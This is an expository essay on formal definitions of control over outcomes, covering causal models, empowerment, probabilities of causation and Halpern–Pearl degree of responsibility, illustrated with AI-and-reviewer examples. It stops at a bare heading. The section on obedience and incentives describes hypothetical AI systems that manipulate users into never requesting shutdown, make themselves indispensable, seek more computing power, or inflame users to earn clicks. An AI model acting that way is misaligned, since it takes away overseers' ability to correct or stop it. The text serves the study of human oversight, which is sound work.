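# Defining control over outcomes by counterfactual dependence and degree of responsibility

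## Causal models, choices and outcomes

An agent has control over an outcome to the extent that its choices determine whether the outcome happens. Philosophers, computer scientists and game theorists have formalized this idea in several ways. The differences between their definitions matter most when more than one agent contributes to the outcome, for instance when a human and an AI system produce something together and someone wants to know how much of the control each had. Some researchers ask whether the outcome would have been different if one agent had chosen differently. Others assign each agent a numerical share of the outcome, measure how much information passes from a choice to its result, or work out what an agent could guarantee regardless of what the others do.

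Much of the current interest comes from the debate about losing control of AI, where writers seldom define control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss-of-control scenarios as those where AI systems come to operate "outside of anyone's control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the phrase "outside of human control". A reader can't tell from either phrase what people had before they lost control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) surveyed existing definitions and found no consensus. Some writers refer to control and others to oversight, and in other industries "loss of control" can mean anything from unauthorised access to personal data to a car veering off its driver's intended path.

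The central complaint of Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, is that even authors who discuss loss of control at length do not first establish what control is. This is mostly fair, though there are exceptions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take control to be the developers' ability to predict or steer a system's behaviour. Both describe control over an AI system, and neither helps much in defining control over a particular outcome that the system and a human brought about jointly.

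Chin and colleagues' own proposal focuses on what people want rather than on the machine. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Hoping to win the lottery is not control under this definition, because the win is not reliable, and neither is wanting the sun to rise, because it rises whether or not anyone acts. They distinguish the *entity* that sets a goal from the *system* that the entity uses to reach it, and the two can overlap completely, partly or not at all.

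This definition works well for asking whether a farmer, a firm or a government is in control of its affairs, but it is less useful for dividing control between two parties. Suppose a reviewer wants a piece of software released, an AI system proposes the release, and the software is released. Whether the reviewer was in control seems to depend on whether the AI counts as her system, which the definition doesn't specify. Chin and colleagues list situations with several interacting agents as further work. Their sunrise clause, however, already contains the idea that the other definitions build on. Calling an outcome a foregone conclusion means that it would have happened whatever anyone did, which is a claim about cause and effect that doesn't need to refer to goals.

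### Structural causal models

The standard tool for making such claims exact is the structural causal model, which Chockler and Halpern describe in *Responsibility and Blame*. *Exogenous* variables represent background facts from outside the model. *Endogenous* variables are the ones the model explains, and each has a range of possible values and an equation that determines its value from the values of the other variables. A *context* is one complete setting of the exogenous variables. As long as no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the equations have exactly one solution in each context.

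A small example shows the parts at work. An AI system proposes a software release or does not (P = 1 or P = 0). Each of *n* human reviewers vetoes it or does not (Vᵢ = 1 or Vᵢ = 0). The release happens (R = 1) only if the AI proposes it and nobody vetoes:

R = P × (1 − V₁) × (1 − V₂) × … × (1 − Vₙ)

The context includes whatever led the AI to propose and each reviewer to decide as she did. If there are three reviewers and the context is one in which the AI proposes and only the first reviewer vetoes, then R = 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 = 0, so the release does not happen.

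An *intervention* sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations as they are. The notation do(V₁ = 0) means "set the first reviewer's veto to 0". In the context above, do(V₁ = 0) gives R = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the release would have gone out without that veto. If two reviewers had vetoed, do(V₁ = 0) would have left R at 0. This is overdetermination, where several choices were each enough for the outcome. The simplest test of control, whether changing one choice would change the outcome, fails in such cases.

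Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose the AI always proposes and there are two reviewers, who read the same test report and both veto when it is bad, which happens half the time. Someone who observes that the first reviewer has not vetoed (V₁ = 0) can infer that the report was good, that the second reviewer has not vetoed either, and that the release went out. The probability of release given this observation is therefore 1. Under the intervention do(V₁ = 0), the first reviewer does not veto whatever the report contains, but the second still vetoes when the report is bad, so the probability of release is 1/2. Only the second probability describes what the first reviewer's silence causes.

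In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) adapt the framework to agents by initially leaving decision variables without equations. Each decision comes with a list of the variables the agent can observe when making it. A *policy* supplies the missing equation, which is a rule from observations to actions. Once every decision has a rule, the model is an ordinary structural causal model. In the veto example, "veto if and only if the report is bad" is a policy, and V₁ = 1 is the action that follows from it when the report is bad.

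Choosing a model's variables can be harder than writing its equations, which Chockler and Halpern remark is usually the easy part. In an example they take from the philosophical literature on causation, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model with only the variables "Suzy throws", "Billy throws" and "bottle shatters", the two throws have identical roles. If the model also has variables for whose rock hits, and an equation on which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does not, then Suzy's throw alone is a cause under their definition. Similarly, if reviewers work in sequence and the first veto closes the file, a model without the order of review omits something that may determine who stopped the release. Any verdict about control is therefore relative to a model, and people who disagree about the verdict may actually disagree about which variables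 to include.

A second example has a different shape. A human sets a switch X to 0 or 1, an AI system sets a switch Y to 0 or 1, and a lamp lights exactly when the switches differ:

L = 1 if X ≠ Y, and L = 0 if X = Y

When the AI's switch is at 0, do(X = 1) turns the lamp on and do(X = 0) turns it off. When the AI's switch is at 1, the effects are reversed. In every context, changing either switch alone changes the lamp, so each party always makes a difference. But neither can keep the lamp in a chosen state without knowing the position of the other's switch. A reviewer in the veto example is in nearly the opposite position. She can hold R at 0 whatever anyone else does, but she makes a difference only if the AI has proposed and no one else has vetoed.

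### Entropy, mutual information and empowerment

Interventions tell whether a choice changes an outcome. To put a size on the link, several of the later definitions borrow from information theory, which Claude Shannon developed for the study of communication. Its basic quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a variable in bits. For a variable Z that takes each value z with probability p(z),

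H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. In the veto example with a single reviewer, if the AI proposes half the time and the reviewer independently vetoes half the time, the release goes out with probability 1/4. The entropy of this outcome is −(1/4) log₂(1/4) − (3/4) log₂(3/4), or about 0.811 bits.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

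I(Z; W) = H(W) − H(W | Z)

where H(W | Z) is the uncertainty about W that remains, on average, once Z is known. With the same reviewer, learning that she vetoed settles the matter, so no uncertainty about the release remains. Learning that she did not veto leaves the release at even odds, since everything now turns on the AI, and 1 bit remains. The average is 0.5 bits, and the mutual information between her veto and the release is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

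Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, turned this into a measure of control. They were looking for a general-purpose utility function for adaptive systems, one that would favour situations with more options without anyone having to specify what the options were for. Counting the available actions would not do, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. So they treated the agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and its later sensor readings as the output, and defined *empowerment* as the capacity of that channel, the largest mutual information the agent could create by varying how it acts. In its one-step form, with A for the action and S′ for the later state,

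E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

The maximum is taken over all probability distributions p(a) that the agent might use to pick its action, so it does not depend on what the agent actually does.

The single reviewer's maximum is about 0.322 bits, reached at a veto rate of three in five, which is slightly more than the 0.311 bits she gets from vetoing half the time. If the AI is certain to propose, her choice determines the release completely. Knowing V₁ then leaves no uncertainty about R, so the mutual information equals the entropy of R, which is greatest, at exactly 1 bit, when she vetoes half the time. The same holds for the human at the lamp when the AI's switch stays at 0. A choice between two certain outcomes therefore gives a maximum of 1 bit. More generally, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based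 Human Power*, point out that empowerment in a deterministic environment is log₂ of the number of distinguishable courses of events the agent can produce, so eight possible courses give 3 bits and one gives 0.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it has no causal direction. The veto carries as much information about the release as the release does about the veto. Klyubin and colleagues argue that capacity does have a causal direction, because it assumes that the sender can set the input at will. Their model removes the arrows from the agent's situation to its actions, which amounts to treating every action as an intervention. This can make a large difference, as with the two reviewers who read the same test report. Because they always act alike, the first reviewer's veto predicts the release perfectly, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If she sets her veto independently of the report,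 her silence leads to a release only half the time, and her empowerment is again 0.322 bits. The rest of the 1 bit is due to the shared report.

Researchers have chosen different outputs for the channel. Klyubin and colleagues count only what reaches the agent's own sensor. If a patient can make a certain neuron fire but never perceives the result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use the state of the environment itself as the output, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the whole sequence of states over a fixed period. These versions agree for a single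 choice with one visible result.

### What the definitions disagree about

People who accept the same equations can still give different answers about how much control a reviewer had, because they have different questions in mind.

Definitions of control differ partly over whether it means an ability or its exercise. Suppose a sole reviewer has approved all hundred releases proposed to her. She could have stopped any of them, so her empowerment over each was 1 bit. But her decisions never varied, so the mutual information between them and the releases is zero. An auditor needs to measure empowerment to find out whether a bad release could be stopped, but it is nearly irrelevant to how much her decisions shaped the last hundred releases. The same problem arises in Carey and Everitt's definitions of obedience in an AI system. Their main definition requires the system to shut down with probability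 1 under an intervention that sets the human's request to "shut down". A weaker version requires only that the system never actually continues after such a request, so any system passes if the human never makes one.

The answer also depends on whether one asks before or after the event. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which. After the shot, the marksman with the live bullets bears full causal responsibility for the death and the other nine bear none. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of *blame* as its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believes before acting. Before the shot, each marksman has a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent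 Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) assign responsibility after an outcome, based on the strategies the agents adopted, and then examine which strategies agents would choose if they expected to bear that responsibility.

In the veto example, no single participant can bring about a release, but the AI and all the reviewers together can. A set of agents considered as acting together is usually called a *coalition*, even if it has only one member. Mu and Najib use coalitions to define even an individual's responsibility. An agent is responsible for an outcome if it belongs to some coalition whose strategies guarantee the outcome, while the other members' strategies alone do not. Measures built for one agent do not always extend to several. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the usual formulation of empowerment does not extend directly to interacting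 agents, because what one agent can bring about depends on how the others behave.

Finally, a definition may apply to a single action or to a whole policy. Suppose one reviewer follows the earlier rule "veto if and only if the report is bad", the AI always proposes, and today's report is good. She does not veto, and the release goes out. Her action was decisive, because a veto would have stopped the release. Replacing her policy with "never veto" would not change today's outcome, but it would raise the long-run rate of release from one half to one. Anyone assessing human oversight of an AI system will usually care about the policy, since an approval provides little check if the reviewer would have given it whatever the report contained.

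None of these definitions is a theory of moral fault, even those that use the words "responsibility" and "blame". Mu and Najib state that they are not formalising moral responsibility, on which they see no clear consensus. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, so their definitions can be applied to an AI system without establishing what it intended. They also leave out an agent's alternatives and the consequences those would have had. In their view, Truman was certainly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether he acted wrongly depends on what else he could have done and what would have resulted.

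## Whether a different choice would have changed the outcome

An outcome *counterfactually depends* on a choice if it would have been different had the agent chosen differently. To make this exact, take a structural causal model in a particular context, and let C be the choice and O the outcome. If the equations give C = c and O = o, then O = o counterfactually depends on C = c when there is some other value c′ such that

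O ≠ o under do(C = c′), in the same context.

The context stays fixed, but anything downstream of the choice C may change. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl evaluate counterfactuals by finding the value of the outcome O in the single solution that remains after the intervention, so every question of the form "what if C had been c′?" has one answer. A choice is *pivotal* if the outcome depends on it, given what everyone else actually did.

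Suppose the AI proposes a release and none of three reviewers vetoes it. Then R = 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, and changing any one choice would make R equal 0, so the AI and all three reviewers are pivotal. With twenty reviewers, all twenty-one parties would be pivotal. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not divided among the parties, and it doesn't shrink as more people join.

A blocked release, by contrast, has at most one pivotal party. If the AI proposes the release and a single reviewer vetoes it, only the reviewer is pivotal, because the release would still have been blocked if the AI had withdrawn its proposal. If two reviewers veto, nobody is pivotal. In the lamp example, the human and the AI are both pivotal in every context.

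### Average effects and probabilities of causation

Someone assessing control often doesn't know the exact context and has to work with probabilities. The most common measure is the *average causal effect*. For a choice and an outcome that each take the values 0 and 1, it is

P(O = 1 | do(C = 1)) − P(O = 1 | do(C = 0))

*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines three other quantities that Pearl proposed. In the definitions below, O₁ is the value of the outcome under do(C = 1), and O₀ is its value under do(C = 0).

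- Probability of necessity: PN = P(O₀ = 0 | C = 1, O = 1). Given that the choice and the outcome both occurred, this is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the choice.
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(O₁ = 1 | C = 0, O = 0). Given that neither occurred, this is the probability that the choice would have brought the outcome about.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(O₁ = 1 and O₀ = 0). This is the probability that the outcome would follow the choice both ways.

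In the veto example, suppose a single reviewer vetoes half the time, independently of an AI that proposes half the time, and let C = 1 mean that she stays silent. In the lamp example, suppose the AI sets its switch by a fair coin flip, and let C = 1 mean that the human sets her switch to 1.

| | Average effect | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's silence, on the release | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
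| Human's switch at 1, on the lamp being lit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A veto would have stopped any release that went out, so PN is 1. When she has vetoed, her silence would have led to a release only if the AI had proposed one, so PS is 1/2. The gap widens with more reviewers. If ten reviewers each independently veto one release in ten, and the AI always proposes, PN for any one reviewer's silence is still 1, but PS is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, because the other nine must also stay silent.

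The lamp lights half the time under do(X = 1) and half the time under do(X = 0), so the human's average effect is 0, even though her choice is pivotal every time. The average effect is PNS minus the probability of the reverse pattern, in which setting the switch to 1 turns the lamp off and setting it to 0 turns it on. Both probabilities are 1/2 here, so they cancel. They can't cancel in the veto example, because replacing a veto with silence never prevents a release. Tian and Pearl call this property monotonicity and show that, where it holds, PNS equals the average effect.

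An experimenter who could see only the human's switch and the lamp could not discover that the human was always pivotal. If a coin flip alone controlled the lamp, the experimental results would be the same, but the human would never be pivotal. Tian and Pearl derive the range of PNS values consistent with experimental data, which for these data is 0 to 1/2. Similarly, if error rates in a trial of human oversight are the same with and without review, the reviewers may have changed nothing, or they may have corrected many errors and introduced just as many.

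*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that more knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range. In the lamp example, a record of the AI's switch is enough to answer the question. Even without such knowledge, a large average effect can be informative about individual cases. Suppose an administrator assigns releases at random to an AI or to people, and 6% of the AI's releases are faulty, against 2% of the people's. The risk is three times as high, so Tian and Pearl's lower bound for PN is 1 − 1/3. When an AI-written release is faulty, the probability that a person's version would not have been is therefore at least two thirds. Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, which corresponds to a PN of at least one half. Tian and Pearl consider this a conservative reading of "more probable than not",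 as long as there is no confounding.

### Outcomes that might have been different

So far every what-if question has had a definite answer, which is hard to accept in some ordinary cases. In an example from *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2024), a patient does not receive a treatment that sometimes works, and she does not recover. A deterministic model has to include a background fact that settles whether she would have recovered with the treatment. The statistician Philip Dawid has long objected that there may be no such fact, and Beckers agrees that models shouldn't have to assume one. Beckers allows an equation to give a set of possible values instead of just one.

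In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), Beckers extends counterfactual dependence to nondeterministic causal models. The outcome depends on the choice if it *might* have been different under some alternative choice, even if it is not certain that it would have been. When the equations are deterministic, "might" and "would" are equivalent, so the new definition is equivalent to the old one.

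Beckers also has a rule for what to hold fixed. If a variable's inputs are the same in the imagined situation as in the actual one, it keeps its actual value, even if that value came about by chance. If its inputs differ, its value is drawn again. Suppose the human has set her switch to 0, the AI's coin flip has set the other switch to 1, and the lamp is lit. The coin flip doesn't depend on the human's switch, so its result stays fixed, and the lamp would certainly have been off had she chosen 1. Now suppose instead that the AI is a language model that receives her setting as input before it samples its own. Had she chosen 1, the model's input would have been different and it might have sampled either setting, so her choice makes only a possible difference to whether the lamp is lit.

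So rerunning a system is also a poor guide to what it would have done. Beckers compares two patients who do not recover. The first receives an unusual treatment, while the second receives the usual treatment and might have recovered with the unusual one. The first patient's result doesn't settle whether the second would have recovered with the unusual treatment, even if their circumstances were identical. An auditor who reruns a language model with a different instruction learns what it can do with that instruction, but not what it would have done with it on the original occasion.

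Adding probabilities to such models raises a further problem. Pearl moves all the chance into extra hidden variables, each of which fixes how some variable would respond to every possible input. These variables usually can't be observed, so PNS typically has bounds rather than a known value. Beckers argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) that in some models the hidden variables represent nothing real, even if the world is deterministic at the finest level of description. He proposes treating the outcomes under different choices as independent when a model already includes every real cause.

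A third lamp responds to each setting of the human's switch with a fresh, irreducibly random event, and lights half the time either way. Because these events are independent, its PNS is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The original lamp had a PNS of 1/2 and the lamp that ignored her had 0, although all three give identical experimental results. Beckers concedes that finding every cause is often very hard, but he thinks it is feasible for systems that people have built, including AI systems. Language models are an awkward case because they normally sample with a deterministic random-number generator. He regards the generator as an implementation detail to leave out of the causal model. An investigator who has logged the seed might reasonably include the generator, and would then get a definite answer about whether a different choice would have changed the outcome.

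### Obedience and incentives in AI systems

Researchers in AI safety have used the same machinery to state what it would take for people to stay in control of an AI system. In the formal model of Carey and Everitt, H = 0 means that a human asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 means that it and any subagents it has created do shut down. Their main definition of *obedience* is then

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

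Obedience guarantees that the human can stop the system, but not that she can keep it running. A system that shuts itself down whatever anyone asks is obedient, even though a different request from her would never change the outcome.

An obedient system can still escape control by influencing whether the human asks it to stop. In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot is trained to maximise the time someone spends talking to it. It could obey every request to stop but manipulate its user into never making one. They therefore add *vigilance*, which means that the human must request shutdown whenever, given the information she has, she should expect to be worse off if the system continues. She may also request it at other times, so a human who always requests shutdown is vigilant however little she knows.

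Another loophole is for the system to make itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause a disaster, even a perfectly vigilant human may never ask it to shut down. *Caution* closes this loophole by requiring that shutdown leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, a neutral level. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient, cautious system that ensures vigilance also gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. Their conditions still permit some manipulation. A system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if the overall result was still good enough for a vigilant human to let it continue.

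Carey and Everitt also formalise the idea that people are in control if the system would still serve them after they changed their minds. Their definition uses a list of possible changes to the human's values, each paired with the change in her behaviour that would accompany it. A system is *non-obstructive* for that list if, after every change, letting it run its policy is at least as good for her, in expectation, as shutting it down. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what she really values, and then does the opposite of what she asks. This chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but it is obstructive because, if the user's values changed so that she simply wanted to be obeyed, her expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

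Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive for all changes that don't themselves undermine vigilance if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. Caution isn't required, so a system that has made itself indispensable can still be non-obstructive. Vigilance and caution are also hard to apply in practice because both refer to the human's true utility function. If designers knew that function, they could have the system maximise it directly and would have much less need for instructions. Obedience avoids this problem, though testing it still requires a definition of shutdown for a system that may have handed its work to others.

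The AI can also influence the human. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) examines when a system would benefit from using that influence. For example, a system that recommends posts might be rewarded for clicks, and its best policy might be to show a user inflammatory posts, which get 60 clicks per hundred, partly because they make her angrier. If she saw the same posts but held the opinions she would have formed from neutral ones, the posts might get only 45 clicks per hundred. The difference of 15 comes from the change in her opinions. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable to the value it would have had under some other decision, while keeping the decision's other effects the same, would change expected utility.

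Such an incentive can arise only if the causal diagram has a path from the system's decision through the variable to its reward. The system has no incentive to influence the user's original opinions, because it can't change them, however useful that would be. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to influence her later opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of her original preferences. The posts might still alter her opinions, but this wouldn't increase the system's reward. The definition leaves out such side effects, so a system can greatly influence someone without having an incentive to do so.

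A path shows only that an influence is possible. Someone who can change something that affects the outcome can't always change the outcome. In an example from Beckers, one variable determines whether a number is positive or negative, and the outcome is the number's absolute value. Changing the number can change the outcome, but this variable can only flip the number's sign, which leaves the absolute value the same.

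### Influence without control

Beckers follows the philosopher James Woodward in treating a cause as a tool that gives a certain amount of control over its effect. He calls the deterministic case "full control" because intervening on the cause is certain to change the effect. By this standard, the human at the lamp has full control over whether it is lit, which seems too generous when she doesn't know whether her switch will turn it on or off.

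Suppose, as a more extreme case, that a man sneezes in the street, a passing driver looks round and misses a turning, and a long series of accidents leads to a war that would not otherwise have happened. The war counterfactually depends on the sneeze, but the man had no control over the war. Even if he had distracted the driver by deciding to cross the road, so that the war depended on a choice rather than an involuntary sneeze, he still wouldn't have controlled it.

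The philosopher Christian List gives a stricter condition in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025). He holds that a mental state is a *difference-making cause* of an action only if the person would not have performed the action without it, and with it would also have performed the action in other, similar circumstances. His example is an intention to vote "yes" in a committee, which leads to a raised arm across many small variations in the situation. List is concerned with people's control over their own actions, but the condition can also be applied to outcomes. The man who crossed the road does not meet it, because crossing a second later would probably not have led to war.

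The condition also distinguishes the two running examples. A veto blocks the release whatever the AI and the other reviewers do. If the AI has proposed the release and nobody else has vetoed it, the release would have gone ahead without the reviewer's veto, so both of List's statements are true and she controlled the blocking. Her silence, however, would not have led to a release if another reviewer had objected. In the lamp example, setting the human's switch to 1 lights the lamp only while the AI's switch is at 0. The human therefore controls the lamp if the AI's switch has been at 0 for years, but not if the AI flips a coin each time, although she is pivotal in both cases. The condition's weak point is the phrase "similar circumstances", since people who disagree about how easily the AI could have acted otherwise will disagree about who had control.

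### Control without influence

Someone can also plainly cause an outcome that doesn't counterfactually depend on what they did. If Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's rock would have shattered a moment later, the shattering doesn't depend on her throw. Likewise, the shutdown of a malfunctioning AI system doesn't depend on the operator who shuts it down if an automatic monitor would have done so a second later. Nor does it depend on any single overseer in a group where each one would have been enough.

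Halpern and Pearl repair the definition by allowing some variables to be held fixed while testing for dependence. Beckers simplifies the model instead. He replaces the link from Billy's rock to the bottle with chance, so the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it and otherwise may or may not shatter. In this model the bottle might have stayed whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. He argues, without relying on intuitions about the example, that someone who has learned a model from limited data should also take somewhat simpler models seriously, and that causal claims describe the dependences those models would contain.

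Both repairs concern causation, and it isn't obvious that they should also apply to control. The operator caused the shutdown, but she couldn't have kept the system running. If control over an outcome requires being able to prevent it, she had no control over whether the system stopped, and at most some over when and how.

In 1969, Harry Frankfurt objected to a similar requirement, that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform some action and will force him if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems as responsible for it as he would have been if Black had not existed. Daniel Dennett makes a related point about Martin Luther, who reportedly said "I can do no other" when he refused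 to renounce his criticism of the Church. People still regard Luther's refusal as a free choice.

List's reply is that Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, and that his unwillingness to do so is compatible with having a genuine choice. This reply doesn't deal with Black, who would have overruled Jones whatever Jones valued. The usual answer to that case is that Jones still had an alternative, since he could have shown the sign that would have made Black step in. Jones would have acted whatever he decided, but his decision determined whether he acted on his own or because Black made him. Frankfurt's defenders respond that an involuntary sign, such as a twitch, is too slight an alternative to explain why Jones is responsible.

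The objection has less force against a definition of control over outcomes, which needn't settle who deserves blame. Suppose a reviewer approves a release for good reasons, but the AI would have published it even if she had refused. She may well be responsible for approving it, but she had no control over whether it was published. Her records would look the same as those of a reviewer whose refusal would have stopped the release. Carey and Everitt's weaker form of obedience also fails to distinguish these two cases, but their main definition distinguishes them by intervening on the request.

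## Degree of responsibility as distance from being decisive

Counterfactual dependence treats all redundant vetoes alike, since none of them is pivotal. But a veto is closer to being pivotal when one other reviewer also vetoed than when nineteen others did, because fewer choices would have to change to make it pivotal. Chockler and Halpern measure this distance with a number, the *degree of responsibility*. It is 1 for a choice that is already pivotal and falls as the number of other choices that would have to change rises.

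The count needs a rule about which changes are allowed, since enough changes could make almost any choice decisive. Chockler and Halpern take the rule from Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause*, which is a cause of one particular event, as opposed to a general tendency such as smoking causing cancer.

### When a choice is an actual cause

In a given model and context, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ when it meets these conditions:

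- AC1: X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2: there is a way to split the endogenous variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, with an alternative value x′ for X and some setting w′ for W, such that
  - (a) φ is false under do(X = x′, W = w′), and
  - (b) φ is true under do(X = x, W = w′), and remains true whichever other variables in Z one also resets to their actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets the other conditions alone.

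AC3 only removes irrelevant parts from a cause. If Suzy throws a rock and sneezes, "throwing and sneezing" is not a cause of the broken bottle, because the throw suffices. AC2 is the main condition. Part (a) requires ordinary counterfactual dependence, but allows some other things to be changed first. Part (b) limits those changes by requiring that the original choice still bring about the outcome after they are made.

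The example of Suzy and Billy shows why both parts are necessary. Let ST and BT stand for Suzy's and Billy's throws, SH and BH for their rocks hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Suzy's rock hits if she throws (SH = ST). Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's does not hit (BH = BT × (1 − SH)). The bottle shatters if either rock hits. Both throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

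To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we put BT in W and set it to 0. The bottle then stays whole without her throw, which satisfies (a). With her throw it shatters, and resetting SH to 1 or BH to 0 makes no difference. This satisfies (b), so her throw is a cause.

The corresponding test for Billy sets ST to 0. The bottle then stays whole without his throw, so (a) holds again. But (b) requires the bottle to shatter even when BH is reset to its actual value of 0, and in that case neither rock hits it. Billy's throw fails the test, as it does with every other split of the variables. In a model without SH and BH, there would be nothing to reset, and both throws would count as causes.

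Part (b) has needed revision. In a counterexample from Hopkins and Pearl, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original definition, A's loading is a cause of the death because it would have mattered if B had shot and C had not. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version requires (b) to hold even when one makes only some of the changes to W. If C doesn't shoot and B still doesn't either, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

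*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the test by allowing other variables to be frozen only at their actual values. Part (b) then always holds, so it can be dropped. Suzy's throw passes the test because, with BH frozen at 0, the bottle survives if she doesn't throw. Billy's throw fails because the bottle shatters whether or not he throws, whichever variables are frozen.

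Overdetermined outcomes have different causes under the modified definition. Suppose three reviewers all veto a release, and one veto is enough to block it. Holding two vetoes fixed leaves the release blocked whatever the third reviewer does, so no single veto is a cause. The three vetoes are a cause only together, and each is *part of a cause*. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier definitions, but the converse does not hold.

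### Counting the changes

If X = x is not a cause of the outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of variables in W that must take a value other than their actual one for AC2 to hold.

When a candidate wins an election 11–0, one voter's switch doesn't change the winner. Five others would have to switch, making it 6–5, before hers could reverse the result. So k = 5 and each voter has degree 1/(k + 1) = 1/6. At 5–4, each of the five winning voters has degree 1 and each of the four losing voters has degree 0. With two candidates and an odd number of votes, a margin of m gives k = (m − 1)/2, so each winning voter has degree 2/(m + 1). This depends only on the margin, so a 56–45 win also gives each winning voter 1/6.

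For the veto example with three reviewers and an AI that has proposed the release, the degrees are as follows.

| What the reviewers did | Each vetoing reviewer | Each silent reviewer | The AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody vetoed, released | none | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| One vetoed, stopped | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two vetoed, stopped | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three vetoed, stopped | 1/3 | none | 0 | 1 |

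If the AI had withheld its proposal and all three reviewers had vetoed anyway, the AI and each reviewer would have a degree of responsibility of 1/4. In the lamp example, the human and the AI each have degree 1 in every context.

Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the bottle shattering and Billy 0, but in the model with only the throws, both get 1/2. In the richer model, holding BH at its actual value of 0 makes Suzy's throw pivotal. This changes no variable's value, so k = 0 and her degree is 1. But it requires a setting in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his perfectly aimed rock misses. Chockler and Halpern suggest ruling out such unreasonable settings. Suzy's throw is then pivotal only if Billy doesn't throw, which is one change from what happened, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2.

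The modified definition gives the same result without the extra rule. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) sets the degree at 1/k, where k now counts the variables in the cause plus the variables frozen to show that it is a cause. For Suzy these are ST and BH, so her degree is 1/2. Three redundant vetoes together form one cause with three variables, and nothing is frozen, so each veto still gets 1/3.

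| Model and rule | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| Throws only | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Throws and hits, any setting | 1 | 0 |
| Throws and hits, unreasonable settings ruled out | 1/2 | 0 |
| Throws and hits, modified definition | 1/2 | 0 |

The modified definition does better than the earlier definitions in elections with more than two candidates. Suppose A gets 17 votes, B gets 2, and a third candidate, C, gets none. Halpern, who credits the case to Livengood, notes that under the earlier definitions B's two supporters are causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's voters had switched to C, one of B's supporters could have forced a tie by also switching to C. The formula then gives B's supporters a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for A's victory, only slightly less than the 1/8 it gives A's own supporters. Under the modified definition, B's supporters get 0.

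A low degree of responsibility isn't necessarily bad. Chockler and Halpern propose using the measure to test fault tolerance, since a component with degree 1 is a single point of failure. When three reviewers each have degree 1/3 for stopping a release, it would still have been stopped if any two of their vetoes had failed.

### Degree of blame

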